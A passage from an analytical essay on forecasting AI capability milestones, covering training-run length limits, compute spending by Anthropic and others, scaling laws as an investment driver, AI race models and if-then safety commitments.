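which is highest when L = 1/g. With Epoch AI's newer estimates, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A developer who trains for longer than that should lose to one who starts later and finishes on the same day.

The argument assumes that the developer buys its chips and can't change its algorithms partway through. A developer that rents chips could wait until shortly before the deadline and use many more for a short time, if that many are available. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* disputes two of the model's assumptions. A reply to it suggests that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that training runs will still be limited to about a year.

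The limit on the length of training runs also affects saturation dates. Epoch AI found that the leading developers' runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to keep up the same growth, so a forecast that assumes fivefold yearly growth in compute beyond 2027 may give dates that are too early.

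### How long a lead lasts

How much a company loses by delaying a training run depends on how much of the return comes from being ahead. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A model can lose the lead to its own developer's next release, so companies may stay ahead for longer than their models do.

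Cheaper substitutes take longer to arrive. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2026, it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a home computer match the leading models within a year.

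To recover the cost of a $400 million training run during seven weeks in the lead, a company would need to earn $57 million a week from the new model after running costs. If it has seven months before an open model catches up, it needs about $13 million a week. Many customers stay for the tools and contracts around a model even after a rival scores higher, so seven weeks is too harsh a test. But a plan that relies on the model's ability alone to bring in money for two or three years is hard to reconcile with these lags.

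A saturation forecast also gives a funder a rough estimate of when developers will no longer be able to charge a high price for an ability. When several developers reach the top of a benchmark at about the same time, customers can buy that ability from any of them, and open models usually follow within months. A company that wants to sell the ability at a premium therefore has to finish training well before the forecast date. A company that only needs the ability for its own products can usually save the cost of the run by waiting for an open model.

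## Do AI companies and their investors act on such forecasts?

AI developers use score predictions to design training runs, but they decide how much compute to buy mainly by estimating future revenue and watching their rivals. Scaling laws affect those purchases less directly, by supporting a general belief that more compute will keep producing better models. Companies have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars partly because of that belief.

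### Forecasts in developers' own documents

When Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model, it took the training budget as given. It used pilot runs to estimate that a model with about 402 billion parameters would make the best use of that budget. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training had begun. Neither company described using a prediction to decide whether to go ahead with the run.

That is weak evidence that no such decisions happen, because technical reports describe models that companies did train, and a forecast that stops a run leaves no model to write about. One postponed run has become public through the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

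Developers' spending is better evidence of how far they trust forecasts. They spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, partly because, as Epoch AI explains, testing whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale takes a lot of compute. If cheap pilot runs could reliably show this, developers could save most of the money. They evidently prefer to test at intermediate sizes rather than extrapolate a long way from small runs.

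In their comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu also looked at whether followers spend less on experiments than leaders. A follower can read the leaders' papers or train on answers from their models, so it should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, since the share of its compute that went to final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai hardly does. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls by almost half, to about 12%, though this understates the share because Hailuo's experiments are still counted in the total.

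Copying still matters to whoever pays for the experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers.

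### What executives say about buying compute

In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He added that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains", as quoted in theGeek's *OpenAI*. He also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that each further step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. He concluded that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

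The conclusion depends on the third observation, but scaling laws support only the first. Suppose a model costs 1 and earns 3, and each tenfold increase in spending multiplies its earnings by eight. The first four increases pay for themselves, but the fifth costs an extra 90,000 and brings in only an extra 86,000. If each increase instead multiplies earnings by twelve, every increase pays for itself, even though the gains in intelligence are equally predictable in both cases.

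In Merali's experiment, a tenfold increase in compute raised translators' earnings per minute by 16%. A tenfold increase in a model's value would therefore have to come mostly from new uses and new customers, and scaling laws don't predict either.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" might be only one or two years away. He was much less certain how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. He thought that could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He drew the same distinction in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, saying the technology was more predictable than what companies will spend on it.

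Amodei has a bold forecast of AI's abilities, but he sizes Anthropic's compute orders by a more cautious forecast of revenue. The company has to order capacity a year or two before it can use it. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion, so the trend pointed to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis and revenue then grew fivefold a year instead, revenue would reach only $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would leave the company bankrupt.

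Amodei also gave a simplified example of how a company divides its compute. The company spends $100 billion on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to training and research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The table uses his ratio of $3 in revenue for each dollar of serving compute and adds two cases in which demand differs from the plan (all figures in billions of dollars).

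| Customer demand | Compute for serving | Compute left for training and research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 75 | 25 | 125 |

A company that overestimates demand ends up with more compute for training than it planned, at least until it has to raise money for the next order. The first row has three times as much training compute as the last. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that difference equals about eight months of growth, so an error in a sales forecast can move a benchmark's saturation date as much as an error in a scaling law.

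Amodei does use scaling laws in his reasoning about the split. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion a year and multiplies training compute by only 1.4. Because returns are logarithmic, he thinks the money may do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers. Under the relation between compute and ability that Ho and colleagues estimated, a factor of 1.4 is equivalent to about five weeks of progress at the recent pace. A company might still reasonably pay for that, because the median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasts only about seven weeks.

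When Amodei gave this interview, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest cloud companies. By October Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June, while its revenue rose to an annual rate of about $46 billion. The order of events fits Amodei's account, in which revenue determines how much he dares to buy, but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's models also improved quickly over those months.

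Larger companies can afford to buy more infrastructure than they need. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on its July 2024 earnings call that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing, and argued that the company could find other uses for spare infrastructure.

A standard inventory formula shows how much those other uses matter. If a company loses u in profit for each unit it is short and o for each unit it doesn't need, it maximises expected profit by buying enough to meet demand with probability u / (u + o). In Amodei's example, a dollar of compute brings in $3, so u is 2, o is 1 and the probability is 67%. If the company can recover 70 cents of each dollar spent on unneeded compute, o falls to 0.3 and the probability rises to 87%. The formula leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is a reason for Anthropic to order even less. Two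 companies with the same forecast can therefore sensibly place very different orders.

### Where Anthropic's compute goes

Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's spending in unusual detail. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware, which estimated the last two rows from the filing. The percentages are shares of all compute spending.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
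| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Epoch AI found a similar split for all of 2025 in reporting by The Information, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. More than half of Anthropic's compute spending has therefore gone to research throughout this period, and that share has grown.

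Final training runs are probably a small part of Anthropic's compute bill. If they took the same share of research compute at Anthropic as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost between $600 million and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 6% to 15% of the bill. This estimate is rough because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. Even a perfect forecast for the next final run would directly affect only a small part of the bill, though it could also affect which experiments the company runs beforehand.

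Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Each dollar it spent serving paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue, so it could presumably have sold some of the compute it used for research, though perhaps at lower prices. It still kept most of its compute for research. This is evidence that Anthropic expects better models to be worth a great deal, and it is stronger evidence than any interview.

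Anthropic may also have kept training new models because it feared its rivals. Amodei told Patel that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether it acted out of confidence in the trend or fear of rivals.

### Two models that disappointed

GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a large run that fell short of hopes. According to press reports in late 2024, OpenAI staff found that the model, then known as Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. They should have expected that from the compute alone, since GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4.

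The scaling law also seems to have held on Ho and colleagues' scale. By their estimate of compute's effect, tripling compute should add about 0.19 units of ability, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4. Better algorithms over the two years between the models can explain the rest of the gain. GPT-4.5 disappointed because reasoning models were improving faster for less money.

OpenAI responded by changing how it used compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning than from a larger pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. A forecaster who assumed that each new flagship model would use more training compute than the last would probably have been wrong about GPT-5's compute and too pessimistic about its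 score.

Meta had a similar disappointment with Llama 4 Behemoth. In April 2025, while still training the model, Meta previewed it and reported that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Meta then postponed the release, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Without Meta's internal predictions, outsiders can't tell whether a scaling forecast failed or the company trained the model badly.

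The companies treated these setbacks as a reason to change their methods, but they kept buying chips and didn't cut overall spending. Meta raised its capital expenditure further over the following months. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

### Why spending keeps rising

Customer demand explains much more of the spending now than it did a few years ago. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and earned $41 million in revenue. Revenue covered less than a tenth of the compute, so investors must have been paying for expected progress. In the first half of 2025 compute still cost twice the company's revenue. A year later it cost 55% of revenue, and the company had more demand than it could serve.

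That ratio has since risen slightly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about 60% of its $16.8 billion in revenue. Revenue grew 45% over the quarter, slower than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several recent Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a developer's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals', so it has a reason to keep training even if each run brings only a small improvement.

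Mowshowitz also describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Investors are therefore being asked to fund the company based on a forecast of AI capabilities, but the forecast is about AI research in general and includes no benchmark score or date.

The supply of chips and data centres limits how fast companies can act on any of these motives. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, that this amount was tripling each year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data centre give a similar cost of about $11 billion a year, if the owner spreads the construction cost over five years and wants a 10% return. Amodei also said that the industry couldn't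 produce $10 trillion worth of compute for mid-2027 at any price. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Some of that financing comes from companies that sell the compute. Anthropic's suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and AMD, and some of its suppliers already own shares in it or will after the offering. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. A supplier that invests in a developer earns money from the developer's spending even if the resulting model disappoints, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence of confidence in AI progress than an outside investor's would be.

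### Can the revenue cover the cost?

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that pace.

Excluding Oracle, these companies expected to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If what they buy lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, it must bring in $193 billion a year after running costs. That is nearly three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The estimate is probably too high for AI alone, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI and buildings last much longer than chips.

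Goldman Sachs expects AI capital expenditure of about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, according to R&D World. If the companies spread that spending evenly and the same assumptions hold, they will need to earn about $1.7 trillion a year after running costs by 2031.

Anthropic's prospectus implies a market large enough to cover such sums. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company estimated its opportunity at about $40 trillion, based on the value of all the work that knowledge workers did in 2025. The $1.7 trillion would be about 4% of that. But customers will pay less for AI than the work is worth, especially once competitors catch up.

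Anthropic's contracts limit how far it can cut spending if revenue disappoints. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported in September that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

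The most flexible of these deals is with SpaceXAI, for about $37 billion a year at full delivery. Anthropic can cancel it with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. A forecast of weak results for the next model could lead Anthropic to drop that contract. The company would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments into the 2030s, which is further ahead than any benchmark forecast can predict with useful accuracy.

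Stanford University's AI100 project asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the panel thought developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models cost too much. The panel expected further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" and found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns.

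The panel's point about methods fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The panel's expectation of smaller models doesn't imply lower spending, since reasoning and experiments also take a great deal of compute. Its conclusion about returns is compatible with Anthropic's accounts, because a developer can earn good money from customers who haven't yet profited from what they buy. Customers won't keep buying indefinitely without profiting, but Anthropic's had not begun to cut back by September 2026, when the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had left.

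## Does predictable progress speed up AI development?

The best-known argument that predictable progress speeds up AI development comes from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, itself an AI developer. They argued that large models' overall performance improves predictably with compute, which encourages companies to keep building larger ones. But specific abilities appear unpredictably, so companies can't foresee what will happen when they release those models.

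Most research projects require a funder to commit an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain result. A scaling law lets a developer calculate the cost of a model in advance. If some valuable output also improves smoothly as the loss falls, the developer can estimate the return as well. Ganguli and colleagues call this "de-risking" the investment. They also mention scientific curiosity and prestige as motives for building large models.

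"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" uses a timeline as its main evidence of rapid development. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced a burst of models of similar size or larger. This fits the argument that predictable progress speeds up development, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scaling laws. GPT-3 had shown that a model of that size was useful, and companies copy successful products whether or not they can predict how well the next model will perform.

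To illustrate the unpredictable side of AI progress, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend, a task nobody had trained the models to do. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. When the description included race, the largest model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For COMPAS the ratio was 1.92. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for this purpose. They ran the test to show that a harmful ability can develop without the developer noticing. Accuracy rose fairly gradually with size, so a forecaster could have extrapolated it, but it was hard to know that this ability was worth measuring.

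Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, describes scaling laws as a powerful tool for raising investment. They let a research team propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that the model will be worth something. He notes that GPT-3 used about 20,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's first GPT model, although the two designs hardly differed. But he adds that a company paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". For example, GPT-3 had been out for several months before anyone discovered that it gave better answers when asked to write out its reasoning.

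The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major decisions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes further, calling faith in scaling laws "largely responsible" for the boom in AI capital investment. Bowman and Ganguli's team worked at Anthropic, so they probably knew how developers justify large training runs. Their accounts are useful testimony, but nobody has measured how much less companies would have invested without scaling laws.

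Predictability could speed up development by reducing funders' risk, helping suppliers plan, or intensifying rivalry. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Less risk for funders

Suppose two training runs each cost 400. One returns 600 for certain, while the other has an even chance of returning 1,200 or nothing. Both make an average profit of 200, but a company with only 400 to spend would have a 50% chance of going bankrupt if it funded the second, so it might sensibly fund only the first. Predictability can therefore increase investment even if it doesn't raise the average return.

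Predictable progress can also reduce investment. As the earlier pilot-run example showed, better forecasts lead to more runs if funders start out doubtful and to fewer if they start out confident. Ganguli and colleagues made a discouraging forecast after asking language models of various sizes to predict how people would rate films. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, but the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. They extrapolated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, about 15,000 times as many as the model in the reoffending experiment had. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then.

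A scaling law also reduces only the technical part of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

### Suppliers who must build ahead

A larger training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, and their suppliers have to start work years in advance. Suppose a company can build a machine for making the next generation of chips. The machine costs 100, and earns 150 if five other suppliers are ready by the same date and nothing otherwise. The company breaks even if there is a 67% chance that all five will be ready. If each supplier has an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance for all five is 59%, and the company loses 11 on average. At 95% each, the chance rises to 77%, and the company gains 16 on average. A forecast that makes every supplier slightly more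 confident in the others can therefore lead them all to invest, which helps the forecast come true.

The semiconductor industry is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. This became known as Moore's law, and companies began to set production goals by it. The industry later drew up an international roadmap, in which experts started from the law to agree on what chipmakers would need up to 15 years ahead. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* argues that even chief executives had little choice but to keep up, because they believed their partners and competitors would.

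Many accounts, including the Computer History Museum's *1965*, therefore call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore himself came to think it "almost drove" the industry, as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

The history of Moore's law is less clear. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) found that the law seems so accurate partly because people kept changing it. Moore's original argument was about which chips were cheapest to make. By 1975 he attributed the trend to technical improvements instead, and by the early 1980s people were applying the law mainly to memory chips. The doubling time also changed from one year to two, though popular accounts often give 18 months.

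The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Moore drew his first curve through five points from earlier years, so the yearly doubling had begun before anyone forecast it. In 1975, ten years after that forecast, Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to use up most of the remaining gains from cleverer design. The new chips failed because natural background radiation interfered with them, so the slowdown came almost immediately. If a shared forecast could keep an industry on schedule, yearly doubling should have lasted longer.

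Other trends have continued without an agreed schedule. The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly, describes a curve of progress in space travel that correctly predicted the date of the first satellite, although Soviet engineers were working in secret. One correct prediction could be a coincidence, but it shows why a forecast's success doesn't prove that it caused the outcome.

Moore's law may have mattered more after 1975. Chip density kept doubling about every two years for decades, and companies planned around that pace. Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that hardly anyone had studied what determined the pattern. The shared forecast probably helped suppliers invest at the same time, but there is no good estimate of how much slower progress would have been without it.

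Moore's law is also an imperfect comparison for AI. It gave suppliers a date, while a scaling law predicts only the result of using a given amount of compute, whenever someone uses it. Trends in training compute or METR's time horizon are closer equivalents to Moore's law. AI developers also coordinate their suppliers through contracts with guaranteed payments. A supplier with such a contract needs to trust the developer's finances more than any forecast of AI progress.

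### Rivals who see the same curve

If every developer can see that more compute will produce a much better model, each may hurry to build it first and spend less time on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as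 a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- **No information.** No team knows any capability, even its own. All teams choose s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is lower. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability, and the winner's safety depends on the gap Δ between the best two teams.

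To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if Δ is less than *es*, so the leader can choose *s* = Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of Δ = 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

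Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' usually increases the danger further, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners. Exceptions occur when enmity is low and capabilities are similar, as in the fourth row.

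In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The constant *m*, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

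With this change, public information is often safer than private information. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once *m* exceeds 6. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

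Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival. The United States hurried and launched its own satellite four months later.

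These cases make the model easier to understand, but they hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of gap and information. The missile case also depends on a false estimate, while the states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities.

### From rivals' capabilities to scaling laws

Both models are about what teams know of one another's capabilities. A scaling law describes how compute turns into capability, so the models' results apply to scaling laws only with extra assumptions.

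Armstrong and colleagues suggest in a footnote that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively in the no-information condition, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. With a scaling law, a developer can estimate how far its compute is likely to take it, which moves it towards private information. If developers also know each other's compute, they can estimate each other's capabilities, which moves them towards public information. On this reading, scaling laws have made the race more dangerous than it was in 2013. But the model assigns each team's capability independently, while a scaling law gives all developers information about a difficulty they share. If it showed that the goal was still very far off, they might all decide there was no need to hurry.

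Predictability is also connected to how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness (a high *m*) with clear knowledge of how research effort becomes success, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much longer the work would take. It then greatly increased funding, which reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944.

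This is the closest historical parallel to a scaling law attracting investment, but the United States had also entered the war in between, so better forecasts can't explain the whole increase. The race between AI developers is also less decisive, at least for now, because the lead changes often and a company that falls behind can recover. Developers who expected one future AI system to settle the competition would behave more like the states in the model.

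The models also leave out the effect that matters most in Ganguli and colleagues' argument, which is that predictability attracts more money and more competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget and don't let states decide whether to enter the race, so their model can't test this. Armstrong and colleagues do show what happens if more competitors join. With no information, raising the number of teams from two to five increases the chance of disaster from zero to 60% (second row of the table). If scaling laws brought in new developers, that could matter more than anything the existing ones learned about each other.

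### Would companies have spent the money anyway?

Companies may simply spend more as their revenue grows, as Anthropic has done. This is a good objection to crediting scaling laws for today's spending, but it is weaker for 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue and depended on investors. Forecasts probably had their largest effect on investment before AI companies had many customers.

Leading developers have better internal forecasts than the public ones, so a public forecast is more useful to investors, suppliers, governments and developers trying to catch up. It may therefore narrow the leader's advantage more than it speeds up the leader's work, although a leader with closer rivals has more reason to hurry.

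Forecasts can also predict a plateau, but companies may respond by changing methods rather than investing less. Mollick describes how chipmakers began to plan a replacement for their current techniques when they foresaw a limit to them, and OpenAI shifted towards reinforcement learning after GPT-4.5. Developers would probably cut their total spending only if forecasts predicted disappointing results from all the available methods.

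Even a forecast that persuades companies may not change the dates much. If training compute grows fivefold a year and every developer responded by using 10% more from then on, they would reach any given amount about three weeks sooner. Doubling their compute instead would save about five months. A lasting change in the growth rate matters more when developers need a much larger increase in compute. For the hypothetical developer that needed 800 times as much, fourfold instead of fivefold yearly growth would cause a delay of about eight months.

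### Should forecasters publish?

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether public forecasting is worth this risk. Armstrong and colleagues treat information about progress as an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads. They suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge private where enmity between them is high or capability matters most, and to share more where enmity is low and capability matters less. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

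Emery-Xu and colleagues are more favourable to disclosure, at least early in a technology's development. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can make states take unnecessary risks. A sober public forecast could correct such claims. Their example of such claims was the excitement about language models in 2023, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is awkward now because language models have improved so much since then.

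*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that rivals may interpret the same uncertainty differently, so one side's reasonable precaution looks like aggression to the other. Shared forecasts might reduce such misunderstandings. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also favours sharing information about capabilities, though he accepts that it may increase investment.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others published scaling laws for language models in 2020, and also worked on a 2022 paper arguing that such predictability drives rapid development. The later paper recommends better testing, more compute for academics and more research into sudden jumps in ability, so that developers can anticipate harmful abilities as well as overall gains, but it doesn't recommend keeping scaling laws secret.

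That last proposal shows why the dispute is hard to settle. If researchers learn to predict when a model will be able to write dangerous software, they can probably also predict when it will be able to write valuable software, which would further reduce investors' risk. The safety benefit depends on whether developers and governments act on the warning.

The risk also depends on what forecasters publish. A leading developer learns very little from a prediction that a public benchmark will saturate next year, since it has probably made a better prediction itself. A new method for predicting the results of large training runs from very small ones would be more likely to speed up development, because any developer could use it to spend less on failed experiments.

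## Can forecasts of capability help to restrain AI development?

Forecasts can help to restrain AI development if they give developers and governments time to prepare before a dangerous ability arrives. For that to work, somebody has to decide in advance how to respond to a given ability and keep to that decision even when it becomes expensive.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated safety measures, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, illustrates it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with chemical and biological weapons. A developer might set the threshold at a model that gives someone with a college degree, six months and perhaps $50,000 a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model reaches this threshold,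 the developer may release it only if determined users can't get this help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't keep the model.

People who disagree about when such abilities will arrive can accept the same commitment. A sceptic expects it to require little more than regular testing, while a worried person expects it to require safeguards soon. Sixteen AI companies promised in 2024 to adopt policies of this kind. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes a similar proposal for governments, which would decide in advance how policy should respond to possible future conditions.

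### Why a threshold needs a forecast

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* describes a treaty that would bind powerful countries to if-then commitments. The obvious objection is that countries would race until they were close to disaster and hope they could stop there. Whether a developer can stop in time depends partly on how long it takes to build its safeguards.

Suppose the safeguards take 12 months to prepare, and the developer finishes a new model every six months. In month 6, the developer forecasts that the model due in month 18 will cross the threshold. It could start work on the safeguards at once, wait until a model comes close to the threshold (in month 12), or wait until a model crosses it. The table shows how long the developer must hold back the dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, both if the forecast is right and if the crossing comes six months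 early.

| Work on safeguards starts | Wait if the crossing comes in month 18 | Wait if it comes in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| In month 6, because of the forecast | none | 6 months |
| When a model comes close | 6 months | 12 months |
| When a model crosses the threshold | 12 months | 12 months |

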